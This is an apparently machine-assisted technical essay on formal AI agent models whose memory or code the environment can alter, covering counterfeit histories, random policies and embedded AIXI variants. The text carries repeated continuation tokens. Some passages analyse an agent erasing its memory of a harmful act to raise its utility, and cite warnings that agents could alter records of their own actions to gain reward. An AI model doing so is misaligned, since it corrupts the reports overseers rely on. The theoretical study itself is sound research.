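At each step *t*, the environment now outputs a list of actions and observations, which becomes the agent's entire memory state *m* at step *t* + 1. The list may not match what happened. The memory starts empty. Otherwise the agent works as before, treating the list as its history and taking the action with the highest expected utility given that list. The first agents in the paper are unaware that anything could alter the list, much as people don't usually suppose that someone has tampered with their memories.

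An ordinary environment is the special case of a program that copies the old list and adds the latest action and observation to the end. Other programs can shorten, edit or replace the list.

Orseau and Ring call the list in memory the *visible history*. It is *true* if it has one entry for every step so far and entries have only ever been added to the end, with earlier ones left unchanged. Any other visible history is *counterfeit*. A true history can still mislead the agent about the world, since a history containing a wrong reading from a broken camera counts as true if nothing edits it afterwards.

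The agent can't compare its memory with its earlier memories, because it no longer has them, but it can check its visible history in two other ways. The history is *policy-consistent* if the agent would have chosen every recorded action given the recorded observations. It is *watch-consistent* if it has as many entries as there have been steps, which an agent with a trustworthy watch could confirm.

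For example, suppose a machine has a red button, a green button and a lamp that lights up red or green after each press. The agent presses red first and then always presses the colour the lamp last showed. In three steps, it presses red and sees green, then presses green and sees red, then presses red and sees red. The table shows four memories the agent might have afterwards.

| Memory (button–lamp) | True | Policy-consistent | Watch-consistent |
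|---|---|---|---|
| red–green, green–red, red–red | yes | yes | yes |
| red–green, green–red | no | yes | no |
| red–red, red–red, red–red | no | yes | yes |
| red–green, red–red, red–red | no | no | yes |

### What the agent can detect from its memory alone

By Theorem 1, some visible histories are provably counterfeit. The last row of the table is an example, because the agent would have pressed green after seeing a green lamp. The agent checks a history by running its own policy on the recorded observations and comparing the results with the recorded actions. It can catch a false observation only if that observation would have led to an action different from the recorded one. In the third row, the buttons match the false lamp colours, so the check does not detect them.

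The proof assumes that the agent's body does what the agent chooses and that each new entry records the action correctly. Wyeth's hardened AIXI attributes the same kind of mismatch to its arm instead of its memory. An agent that allowed for both explanations could not tell from the mismatch alone which was correct. The check also requires that the agent's policy has not changed. Orseau and Ring point out that if the environment could also modify the agent's code, the agent could no longer check its past actions, because it might have chosen differently then.

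Theorem 2 says that the number of modifications can grow in proportion to the time elapsed while the visible history stays policy-consistent. A *modification* is a step at which the old memory is not an exact beginning of the new one. The proof describes an environment that repeats this cycle:

1. It lets the memory grow normally for *N* steps.
2. It cuts the memory back, keeping half of the new entries, and changes the last observation that remains.

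With *N* = 4, each cycle takes four real steps, leaves two new entries and makes one modification. After 100 cycles, 400 steps have passed, the agent remembers 200 of them, and the environment has made 100 modifications. (Read strictly, the indices printed in the proof keep three entries per cycle, which would give 300 remembered steps. The number of modifications would be the same, and the agent still wouldn't detect them.)

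The agent notices nothing because no recorded action comes after the altered observation. Suppose the first two of four entries in the lamp example are red–green and green–red. The environment deletes the last two entries and changes the lamp colour in the second from red to green. The agent pressed red after the original second entry, and it now presses green. Someone running the machine has seen both responses, but the agent remembers only the later one. An interrogator could likewise ask a question, erase the answer and ask again in different words. Orseau and Ring conclude that the environment may get more information out of the agent than the agent can detect.

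This works on any deterministic policy, however intelligent the agent, so more computing power would not help. A second record to check its memory against might help. In a small qualitative test in *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), a language-model agent often noticed altered notes while it could still compare them with its conversation, but it never recovered from an altered fact once the conversation was gone.

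### Agents with a trustworthy watch

An agent with a watch could detect the environment's tampering in Theorem 2, because the watch would show 400 steps while the agent's memory held only 200 entries. Orseau and Ring therefore turn to environments that invent enough entries to keep the count right. For three agents with different utility functions, they offer statements with supporting arguments instead of theorems, because full proofs would require more formalism.

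The *prediction-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 whenever it sees the observation it considered most likely, and 0 otherwise. If the lamp is always red, or always green, the agent soon predicts that color every time, and its button presses settle into a pattern that a program can compute. So an environment could show red until both patterns would have settled, then switch the memory at every step between an always-red history and an always-green one. It would fill in the presses the agent would have made in each history, taking the early ones from a stored list and computing the rest. Both histories would pass both checks, and the number of modifications would grow without limit.

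The patterns have to be computable because the environment is a program, and a program can forge the agent's past only if it can reproduce the agent's behaviour. The ideal agents in these models are in general incomputable.

According to the second statement, a *reward-seeking agent* such as AIXI is vulnerable to the same trick. In some environments it eventually stops exploring, and its behaviour becomes computable. A designer could make it explore more, but to keep collecting rewards it would still have to spend a growing share of its time using what it already knows. Orseau and Ring argue that the trick still works if a program can predict when the agent will do this.

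The third agent, the *knowledge-seeking agent*, gets more utility from observations it would have considered less probable beforehand, so it gains by ruling out as many hypotheses about the environment as it can. Orseau and Ring argue that no environment can modify its memory infinitely many times and keep passing both checks. Suppose a program could always predict that the agent will press red. Then there could be a second environment that responds to red exactly as the real one does but differently to green. The agent would never press green, so it would never find out which of the two it was in. That would contradict Orseau's (2011) proof in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that such an agent eventually explores its world optimally. If no program can keep predicting the agent's actions, it seems that none can keep forging a record of them.

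Orseau and Ring admit a gap in this last step. A forger might not need to predict anything if a simple rule, such as swapping all the 0s and 1s, could turn the existing record into another consistent one. That particular rule fails because the agent's first action is always the same, but they don't exclude every other rule. Another problem is that Orseau's proof concerns agents whose memory nothing can modify. The claim also doesn't limit the number of forgeries, so an environment could fool the agent a million times without contradicting it.

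Another weakness of the 2011 agent is that it works only in deterministic environments, as Orseau said in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*). It may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) also covers an agent that seeks information about which environment it is in, which is meant to avoid this problem. The environments in Orseau and Ring's argument are all deterministic, so noise doesn't undermine the argument, but it does limit how far the result might extend to the real world.

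Orseau and Ring argue that an agent can defend its memory with encryption only if the environment gives it some means of changing that memory, and many environments don't. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it more realistic to assume that the agent has a small secure memory that the environment can neither read nor modify. The agent could store secret keys there and use them to compute a short code for each piece of ordinary memory. If the environment altered a piece, it would no longer match its code. Protecting the secure memory would then be useful to the agent whatever its goal.

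Hibbard's proposal works by putting a small part of the memory back outside the environment, as in a Cartesian model. The codes can show that a piece of memory has changed, but not what it contained before. An old piece with its old code would still pass the check, unless the secure memory held something like a page count to reveal the substitution.

### When a random policy does better

Theorem 3 concerns what the agent should do, and it applies to any kind of stored memory, not only lists of past events. It describes a simple environment with two memory states, *o*₀ and *o*₁:

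1. At steps 1 and 2, the environment outputs *o*₀, which carries a reward of 0. It keeps its own record of the agent's action at step 2.
2. From step 3 on, it outputs *o*₀ again if the agent repeats its action from step 2. If the agent does anything else, it outputs *o*₁, which carries a reward of 1.

Suppose there are two buttons and the agent is deterministic. At step 2 its memory is *o*₀, and it presses, say, red. At step 3 its memory is again *o*₀, so it presses red again, gets no reward, and returns to *o*₀. It presses red forever, for an average reward of 0. An agent that tosses a coin at every step presses the other button half the time, for an average reward of 1/2.

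Orseau and Ring give the random policy's average reward as 1/|*A*|, where |*A*| is the number of actions, but their construction seems to give 1 − 1/|*A*|. A uniformly random choice repeats the action from step 2 with probability 1/|*A*| and earns the reward otherwise. The two formulas agree for two actions, but for ten they give 0.1 and 0.9. With only one action, the agent must repeat it and get 0, whereas the printed formula gives 1. The theorem holds either way for two or more actions. The corrected value makes it stronger, because the random policy's advantage then grows with the number of actions. Hibbard repeats the printed value.

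The agent doesn't need to toss a coin at every step to do well here, because chance only has to get it out of the loop once. Suppose it presses red 99% of the time when its memory is *o*₀ and always presses green when its memory is *o*₁. In 99% of runs, it presses red at step 2. In those runs it eventually presses green by chance, gets the reward, and its memory becomes *o*₁. From then on it presses green and is rewarded every time. Its long-run average reward is about 0.995, counting the 1% of runs in which it presses green at step 2.

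A deterministic agent could also get out if it knew the time. It could press red at step 2 and green at every later step, and would receive a reward of 1 each time from step 3 on. The deterministic agent in the theorem fails because it cannot tell step 3 from step 2.

Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, use an example to show how much an agent can gain by keeping track of time. An agent moves along a row of numbered cells, many of which look alike. In each cell, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, and the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. Rewards are discounted by 10% per step. An agent that uses its full history can earn a total of 10, while the best deterministic rule based only on how the current cell looks earns 4.022. The best rule that can also vary over a repeating cycle of three steps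 earns 7.479, and a cycle of nine steps raises this to 9.607.

Theorem 3 has a close precedent from 1994. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, describe a world with two states that look the same to the agent. Action A earns a payoff *R* in the first state and moves the agent to the second, where only action B earns *R* and moves it back. The wrong action costs *R* and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always takes the same action earns *R* at most once and then loses *R* on every step. An agent that chooses by coin toss averages 0 per step, and its advantage grows without limit as *R* increases. Alternating between A and B does better still, but the agent must remember how much time has passed.

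Singh and colleagues gave their agent no memory because they wanted to study learning without it. Orseau and Ring's agent can have any amount of storage and computing power, but the environment makes it forget. This extends the earlier result to agents that would otherwise remember everything. A worst-case environment doesn't show how often randomness helps in practice, however, and *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites experiments by Cohen and Parmentier that cast doubt on how general the advantage of randomness is.

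Hibbard compares Theorem 3 to matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. A player who chooses by a fixed rule can lose every round to someone who works out the rule, while a player who chooses at random wins half the rounds on average. The environment in the theorem needs only a record of one action that the agent has forgotten, so it doesn't have to work out a rule.

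However, random choice makes it harder for an agent to check its memory. A deterministic agent can recognise a false record because it contains an action the agent would never have taken. An agent that presses either button with equal probability might have taken any of the recorded actions, so it can't use them to determine whether the record is genuine. Orseau and Ring list this problem among their open questions.

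### An agent that knows its memory may change

The last agent in the paper allows for changes to its memory. Because of Theorem 3, it may choose at random. It doesn't know how many steps have passed, and its memory is its only evidence of what it has done. For one possible environment ν and one policy π, the value after history *h* is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid m) \sum_{o} \nu(o \mid h, a)\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(o) + V^{\pi}_{\nu}(hao)\bigr]$$

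where *m* is the latest memory state and γₜ is the weight given to step *t*. The history *h* contains every past action and every past memory state. The environment's next output may depend on all of *h*, but the agent's action can depend only on *m*. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value from an empty memory, averaged over all the environments the agent considers possible.

This defines the best policy, but it doesn't give an agent with memory *m* a way to infer which environment it is probably in. If the agent tries to work out its best action one step at a time, it runs into a regress. To choose at step *t*, it has to simulate itself at step *t* + 1 with its new memory. The simulated agent doesn't know which memory came before, so it has to simulate itself arriving from every memory it might have had. Each of those earlier versions also has to look ahead. AIXI avoids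 the regress because it knows its past. The absent-minded driver problem in game theory is a smaller version of this problem, in which a driver cannot tell whether he has already passed a junction.

Orseau and Ring end the regress by not asking what the agent would have done. They consider every possible sequence of past actions and give all sequences of the same length equal weight. The probability of memory state *m* is then

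$$\rho^{*}(m) = \sum_{q} w_q \sum_{t} \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{\text{number of action sequences of length } t \text{ after which } q \text{ outputs } m}{|A|^t}$$

Here *q* is a possible environment and *w*_q its prior weight, which is larger for simpler programs. The fraction with |*A*|ᵗ is the share of action sequences that lead to *m* at step *t*. Γ is the sum of all the step weights γₜ, so dividing by it keeps the total probability from exceeding 1. Early steps must count for more, because equal weights over infinitely many steps would have an infinite sum.

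In the simplest case, the environment ignores the agent's actions. Let the step weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An environment that always outputs the same memory state gives that state a probability of 1. An environment that outputs each possible memory state once gives the third one a probability of 1/8.

Orseau and Ring then compare three environments for an agent with two actions, 0 and 1. The "copycat" writes the agent's past actions into its memory. The "static" environment always outputs one fixed string. The "print ones" environment outputs a string of *t* ones after *t* steps. Suppose the agent finds the string 11 in its memory and these are the only possible environments, with equal prior weights and 11 as the static string. With the step weights above:

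| Environment | When it outputs 11 | Contribution to ρ*(11) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | at every step | 1/3 | 76% |
| Print ones | at step 2 | 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 | 19% |
| Copycat | at step 2, after one action sequence in four | 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/48 | 5% |

So the agent should be 95% confident that the string is not a record of its actions. If it had found 01 instead, only the copycat could have produced that string, and the agent could be sure that it had taken action 0 and then action 1.

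The paper's examples use long strings and give simpler programs more weight. In both examples, the copycat is the only environment in which memory records what the agent did, and it has the least weight of the environments that fit the memory. For a random-looking string of length *L*, the copycat's contribution is proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, because only one action sequence in 2ᴸ produces the string. The static environment also contributes about 2⁻ᴸ, because its program has to contain the whole string, but the copycat contributes even less because the string can appear only at step *L*. For a string of *L* ones, a short program is enough for the static environment, which contributes far more than the copycat. Orseau and Ring conclude that the copycat has little influence on the probability of a memory.

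Averaging over all action sequences also has a drawback that they don't discuss. It gives actions the agent would never have taken as much weight as those it would have taken, so it discards the evidence that Theorem 1 uses to identify a false record. They do point out that the discounting makes complex memories seem less probable. Counting only the first time each memory state appears would remove the need for discounting, but they aren't sure that this would give the right probabilities. They say one could use the prior to define equations similar to AIXI's, but they don't write those equations out. They also suspect there may be no perfect way to assign the probabilities.

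### A utility function that ranks memories

The equation above also makes the utility at each step depend only on the current observation. Step *t* contributes γₜ*u*(*o*ₜ), whereas in Orseau and Ring's version of the ordinary model it contributes γₜ*u*(*ao*₁:ₜ), where *ao*₁:ₜ is the whole sequence of actions and observations up to that step. Orseau and Ring don't comment on the change, and what follows is an inference from their equations.

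*o*ₜ is the agent's next memory state, so *u*(*o*ₜ) equals *u*(*m*ₜ₊₁). Two runs in which the agent has the same memories at the same times therefore have the same total utility, whatever else happened. This is memory-based utility, in which the agent ranks its own memories and a counterfeit memory has the same utility as a true one with the same contents.

Suppose the agent has just moved to w2 and remembers the killing. Its utility function assigns 0.2 to that memory and 0.9 to one in which the happy people had always been there. If one step remains and an "erase" button makes the environment output the second memory, the agent presses it, because pressing it yields 0.9 instead of 0.2. The new agent can plan this, unlike plain AIXI, because the environments it considers include ones that output a memory without the killing. If its utility function ranked the two memories the other way round,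 the agent would keep the true one, but it would also accept a false memory of a killing that never happened.

The utility *u*(*o*ₜ) depends only on the latest observation, as it does for reward-seeking agents in the ordinary model. In the ordinary model, however, the agent keeps its earlier observations even if it arranges to receive false ones from then on, as with the "delusion box" in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. In the new model, *o*ₜ replaces everything the agent remembers. Theorem 3 already works this way, since it assigns rewards to the memory states *o*₀ and *o*₁.

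*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) warns of a similar problem in practical systems. If an agent's reward depends on what it reports from memory about its performance, the agent might find that it can get more reward by altering its memory of its actions than by acting differently.

Orseau and Ring could have kept a history-based utility, *u*(*hao*), in the memory-modifying environment instead of using *u*(*o*ₜ), because the value function still takes the full history *h* as its input. The agent couldn't calculate that utility from what it remembers, but it wouldn't need to, because the equation compares policies in advance over complete runs. If the utility is 0.2 for any history that contains the killing, pressing "erase" is worth no more than not pressing it.

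## What is memory when the agent is computed by its world?

In Orseau and Ring's memory paper, the environment can rewrite everything the agent remembers, but it cannot change the agent's code, which runs on a machine outside the environment. Their companion paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removes both protections, first by putting the agent's code and memory in the environment, and then by having the environment carry out the agent's computation as well.

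### Code and memory in the environment

The starting point is an agent that can rewrite itself. At each step, its policy reads the latest observation and outputs an action and the policy it will use at the next step. The agent's program and data share a fixed number of bits. It remembers an observation only if it writes that observation into its next policy. Memory and code are therefore stored in the same place, and any change to the memory also changes the policy.

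In the *space-embedded* version, the agent only proposes its next policy, and the environment writes the actual one. Suppose the robot that sorts parts keeps its instructions on slips of paper next to its notes. It may propose to add a slip that reads "tray 4 checked", but a draught can carry off that slip, or the slip that tells the robot how to read the others. Actions and observations no longer need channels of their own, because the environment can read the slips and write new ones. If *h* stands for all earlier policies and proposals, the value of the current policy π<sub>t</sub> is

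$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{\pi'} \pi_t(\pi') \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h\,\pi_t\,\pi')\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(h\,\pi_t\,\pi'\,\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1},\, h\,\pi_t\,\pi')\bigr]$$

Here π′ is the proposal, ρ gives the probability of what the environment writes in response, γ<sub>t</sub> is the weight of step *t*, and π<sub>t</sub>(π′) is the probability that the current policy makes that proposal. A separate machine with unlimited computing power calculates the proposal instantly.

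An agent in this model can predict that people will update its code or fit it with new sensors. It also has no guarantee of doing well, however clever it is. For any reward-seeking agent, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. The environment can do this because it has access to the agent's code. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

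### The environment does the computing

Real computers use the world's time and energy, so in the *space-time-embedded* version the environment, rather than an outside machine, works out the proposal. It produces the proposal π′ with probability ρ′(π′ | *h* π<sub>t</sub>), which replaces π<sub>t</sub>(π′) in the equation. Both sums now describe the environment, so their probabilities can be multiplied. Suppose the robot's processor has a 95% chance of working out that it should add the slip, and a slip, once added, has a 90% chance of staying on the table. The chance of finding the slip there at the next step is then 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%. If the slip is missing, the model doesn't need to record whether the processor or the draught caused it.

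Once the two stages are merged, each step has a single result, the next embedded state, and the equation shrinks to

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

where π<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the sequence of states before step *t* and π<sub>1:t</sub> is the sequence up to and including it. The best agent is the initial program π<sub>1</sub> with the highest value among all programs up to a certain length. Without that limit, the best program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, and afterwards the program may grow or shrink as the environment allows.

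AIXI's equation takes a maximum over actions in every cycle. This one takes a single maximum, over initial programs, and then averages over what happens. According to Orseau and Ring, only whoever writes the initial program exercises genuine choice. The equation ranks programs by their consequences, and the winning program need not contain the utility function or any representation of it. So if the best program erases some of its records, this shows only that programs that do so score higher, not that the program has a motive for erasing them.

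The final equation has no symbol for memory. Everything the agent has stored is somewhere in π<sub>t</sub>, mixed with its code and anything else there. The equation also contains a complete record of the past, π<sub>&lt;t</sub>, but this is available only to the person doing the evaluation, since the running program has only what is in π<sub>t</sub>.

The utility function ranks the whole sequence π<sub>1:t</sub>, so it is history-based in general, though a designer can choose one that depends only on the last state. The designer also determines what the sequence covers. Orseau and Ring explain that after the first step, π<sub>t</sub> is a window onto the part of the environment that the utility function uses. The window may show only the bits that began as the agent, or the whole environment. In the w2 case, a window on the whole environment includes the killing, and a later wipe does not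 remove it from the sequence. A narrow window would show the killing only through its effects on the agent's own bits.

### A heart in a grid of cells

Orseau and Ring illustrate the model with a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. The agent starts as a square of cells. With a limit of 10,000 bits, the designer can fill in a square of 100 by 100, and the cells around it may start in any pattern.

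The square contains a particular pattern, the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders can cross the grid and destroy the heart, so the agent has to avoid them, which may require learning about its surroundings. Orseau and Ring describe the best initial program as the one whose heart survives for the most steps on average. That is only approximately right, because earlier steps have more weight. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a heart that always lasts exactly two steps scores 0.75. A heart that lasts one step half the time and ten steps the other half scores slightly less, although it survives for 5.5 steps on average.

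Suppose the agent keeps a note of where gliders come from. In the Game of Life, a two-by-two block of live cells stays unchanged unless something disturbs it, so a block in a certain place could mean "from the north" and an empty patch "from the south". The note is memory because it depends on the past and affects what the agent does next. A glider can erase the note as easily as it can destroy the heart. The survival utility gives the note no value of its own, so losing it matters only if the heart dies sooner as a result.

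The paper also mentions a utility function that counts the live cells in the entire grid, which gives the note a value unrelated to its meaning. A block adds four live cells and an empty patch adds none. If nothing else changed, the agent would lose utility by erasing a true note that gliders come from the north, and would gain just as much by writing a false one. A utility function that ranks complete world-states can thus rank an agent's memories regardless of what they mean.

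It can also be hard to say which cells are the agent's memory. The heart and the cells around it may drift away from the original square, and the boundary between agent and environment may disappear. If the agent leaves a block far outside the square and comes back to it later, the block works like Alice's folded page. Orseau and Ring list several questions that can be asked in their model, including where an agent's boundary lies and what it means for an agent to die, but they leave them open. Their model has no rule for when a change to some cells counts as forgetting and when it counts as one agent replacing another.

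### Does the model assume too little?

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter accept that the space-time model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness. But the model makes so few assumptions that they are "not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence."

The final equation supports their complaint. It holds for any ρ, including an environment that scrambles the agent's bits at every step, so that no program can remember anything. Whether an agent should keep notes depends on how long the notes last, and in the equation only ρ determines that. The theorems about false memories, by contrast, depend on a stronger assumption, that nothing can change the agent's code.

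Orseau and Ring concede part of this. They write that they greatly lack insight into ρ, their term for the universe we live in. They also say that for narrow AI their model might be a step backwards from earlier work by Stuart Russell, which kept a limited agent separate from its environment, because their model hides the exchange of actions and observations. In its favour, they write that their equation precisely represents the goal of people trying to build a general intelligence in our world. They add that, unlike Russell's simpler definition, it captures the fact that the environment computes agents and can modify them, so they are mortal. They also note that our universe lets intelligent patterns persist over long stretches of space and time, "partly thanks to our protective skulls", and that a fuller theory would need to include this regularity.

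The two sides judge the model by different standards. It predicts almost nothing about how intelligent agents behave until someone specifies ρ. It is more useful for stating a problem, because a designer can describe a wiped disk or a damaged program without first deciding that some part of the agent is safe. It also requires the designer to say which part of the world the utility function ranks.

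### Agents that predict their own actions

Other researchers have changed AIXI less drastically. They leave its memory alone and change what it can predict.

AIXI cannot exactly represent a world that contains another AIXI, because its hypotheses are programs and no program can compute what AIXI does. *Reflective AIXI* widens the set of hypotheses to include programs that consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of any program, including programs that consult the same oracle. The oracle sometimes answers at random, which keeps it from contradicting itself. An agent with these hypotheses can represent worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, partly because an algorithm can approximate such an agent better and better over time. However, they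 consider it a serious limitation that the approach still assumes unlimited computing power.

*Self-AIXI* is uncertain about its own policy and learns to predict it, but keeps those predictions separate from its predictions about the environment. *Joint AIXI*, Wyeth and Hutter's variant, combines them. Each of its hypotheses describes a single process that generates the entire sequence of actions and percepts. When joint AIXI considers an action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that assigned that action a higher probability, and then predicts the next percept.

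After this change, the model can fail to learn an environment that AIXI learns easily, one that returns each action as the next percept. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the correct percepts falls towards zero. No computer program could produce such a sequence, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI ever would. Rescaling the model's probabilities to add up to 1 at each step also lets it learn any deterministic environment. The model has every past action and percept available when it fails, so lost memory is not the cause.

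Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop the joint approach into a full theory. Each hypothesis, which they call a *universe*, gives probabilities for the agent's next action and for the next percept, based on everything that has happened so far. The agent updates its beliefs about universes after each action as well as each percept, so it can treat its own choices as evidence about other agents that resemble it. For example, two identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma might each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. An agent that is sure its twin will make the same choice cooperates, because it expects to earn 2 rather than 1.

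In both theories, however, the agent acts on a complete and unedited history. Joint AIXI's predictions and policy take the whole sequence of past actions and percepts as input. Meulemans and colleagues say that their agent conditions on its entire life history as one unbroken sequence, and they explicitly exclude cases in which the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy. So the world these agents predict includes their own behaviour but not their memory.

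The robot with the coin and the magnet shows why this matters. A prize worth 1 is behind the left door, the robot has seen the L, and a coin worth 0.1 lies beside a magnet that will wipe its disk. Suppose earlier magnets have wiped the robot several times and engineers restored its record each time, so its history shows it opening doors at random after every wipe. The values below are inferred from the paper's definitions and omit discounting.

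- The embedded Bayes-optimal agent, the main agent in the theory, can predict that it will open a door at random. When it plans, though, it replaces that prediction with the best possible use of its complete history, which is to open the left door. It values taking the coin at 1.1 and leaving it at 1, so it takes the coin.
- A one-step planner chooses only its present action and assumes that it will afterwards behave as it predicts. It values taking the coin at 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and leaves it.
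- A two-step planner chooses both its present action and the door. It again arrives at 1.1 and takes the coin.

Here an agent that plans further ahead does worse, because it wrongly expects to remember the L at more of the steps it plans over. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a fixed number of planning steps can fail to converge to the best response, and they treat this as a shortcoming. In this example, the short horizon protects the robot, but only because the robot can learn from a restored record of earlier wipes, and the theory cannot represent an agent acting on a damaged record.

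### Policies that start from a memory

In *The World Is Bigger!*, by contrast, the automaton's internal state is a region of the environment's state, so any process that reaches that region can overwrite what the automaton has stored, whether or not the automaton can predict its own behaviour.

"Embedded" therefore covers at least two separate changes to the Cartesian model. One makes the agent part of what it predicts, and the other lets the world alter the agent.

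| Model | What it predicts | What its next action depends on | What the world can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts | Full history | Nothing in the agent |
| Reflective AIXI | Percepts, even in worlds with agents like itself | Full history | Nothing in the agent |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own actions, separately | Full history | Nothing in the agent |
| Joint AIXI; embedded Bayes-optimal agent | Percepts and its own actions, together | Full history | Nothing in the agent |
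| Agents in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* | Percepts, or memory states | Memory state | Memory |
| Space-embedded agent | Whatever its code works out | Current code and memory | Memory and code |
| Space-time-embedded agent | Whatever its code works out | Current state of the environment | Memory, code and computation |

Researchers disagree about which agents count as embedded. Wyeth and Hutter list reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI among the embedded versions of AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues classify both as "decoupled", their word for agents that do not regard themselves as part of the environment. Neither classification depends on whether the world can alter the agent's memory.

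Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested defining policies on memory states instead of histories, so that agents need not trust their memory. The last agent in Orseau and Ring's memory paper has a policy of this form. In the example of the two doors, the robot's memory after the magnet is blank whichever side the prize is on, so its policy must do the same thing in both cases and will find the prize half the time. A robot that compares such policies in advance values the coin at 0.6 and leaves it. It needs no experience of earlier wipes to do this, but it must know what the magnet does.

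The same approach works for false memories. Suppose the robot writes down the side it saw, and a prankster swaps the letter 80% of the time. If the robot takes its note as a true record, it opens the door the note names and finds the prize 20% of the time. If it knows about the prankster and compares policies on memory states, it uses the note as evidence and concludes that the best policy is to open the other door, which succeeds 80% of the time.

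### Rewriting an embedded model as a Cartesian one

One can often describe an embedded agent in Cartesian terms by treating its memory as part of the environment. For the robot with slips of paper, the environment then includes the slips and shows them all to the agent as a percept at the start of each step. The agent becomes a fixed rule that depends only on the latest percept. If the rule is the same as before, every event has the same probability as in the embedded model.

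But the best rule may differ. The Cartesian model contains a history of every slip the agent has seen. AIXI in the robot's place would use that history, so it would still know what a slip said after a draught had blown it away. Likewise, the deterministic agent that never gets a reward in the memory paper's two-button environment could get one if it had the full history, because it could then work out which step it was on. To preserve the best choice as well as the events, a translation has to forbid the agent to use any percept except the latest, which puts the forgetting back into the model.

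If the world can also alter the agent's code, the agent has no fixed rule of its own, so the code must be modeled as part of the environment too. The only choice left outside the environment is which program to start. The final equation in the space-time paper has this form. One could read it as a Cartesian model in which the agent is the programmer, who acts once and then watches. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that programmers are also part of the environment, but the equation still treats the first program as selected from outside it.

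Meulemans and colleagues ask whether another translation is possible, from an agent that has beliefs about universes to an ordinary one that has beliefs about environments. The obvious method is to split every universe into its policy and its environment, keep the environments, and give each the probability its universe had. They show with a small example that this can change the agent's predictions.

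In a version of their example, an agent presses a red or a green button and a lamp then lights up red or green. There are two equally likely universes. In universe A, the agent presses red 90% of the time, and the lamp lights up red 90% of the time whichever button the agent presses. In universe B, both probabilities are 10%.

| Button–lamp | Universe A | Universe B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| red–red | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
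| red–green | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| green–red | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| green–green | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

An agent with beliefs about universes treats its own press as evidence. Pressing red raises its probability of universe A from 50% to 90%, so it gives a red lamp a probability of 0.41/(0.41 + 0.09), or 82%. The split agent updates only on what it perceives, so its probability of universe A stays at 50% after the press. It gives a red lamp a probability of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1, or 50%. In general, if ε is the probability of the unusual result (here 10%), the first agent gives a red lamp a probability of 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), while the split agent always gives it ½.

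If a red lamp is worth 1, the first agent expects 0.82 from pressing red and 0.18 from pressing green, so it presses red. The split agent is indifferent. The button has no effect on the lamp in either universe, so pressing red is only good news about which universe the agent is in. Evidential decision theory, which Meulemans and colleagues adopt, counts such news in favour of an action, but causal decision theory does not.

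They also point out that this kind of agent can always be translated into an ordinary agent with the same best policy. The ordinary agent is certain of a single environment, which is defined to copy the first agent's predictions after every history. For example, a red lamp has a probability of 82% after a red press and 18% after a green one. The two agents still differ in what they are uncertain about. That could matter if they explored to reduce their uncertainty, because an agent already certain of its environment would have no reason to explore.

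The example is about actions as evidence. It doesn't address memory, because it lasts for only one press and one flash of the lamp, which leaves the agent no past to forget. The translation that always works also depends on perfect memory, because the new environment responds to the complete history and the new agent receives all of it. Memory is outside the world in both the original model and the translated one.

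A universe of this kind can represent a memory wipe only through what the agent does afterwards, such as opening a door at random. That behaviour belongs to the universe's policy part, which the split discards. The embedded Bayes-optimal agent also discards the policy part when it plans, which is why it takes the coin. To keep the wipe, a translation would have to make the new agent's policy depend on what is left in its memory. Otherwise, the translation gives an agent that has just moved to w2 its full history back, so the agent can no longer forget the killing, even if its utility function ranks a w2 without the memory higher.

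## When does erasing memory raise an agent's utility?

Armstrong's theorems for translating between reward functions and utility functions also rely on a full history, because each world includes everything the agent has observed. If a world is only a present state, and the agent can erase its memory of how it got there, the translation fails in one direction.

In the two-world case, let w1 be worth 0 and w2 be worth 10. The killing counts −15 wherever a utility function takes account of it, and erasing the memory of it uses battery charge worth 1.

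### Armstrong's theorems

In *Utility versus Reward function*, Armstrong starts with an agent that knows it will act exactly *n* times. Theorem 1 turns any reward function *R* into a utility function by adding up the rewards along the history *h* that a world contains:

$$U_R(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} R(h_{1:i})$$

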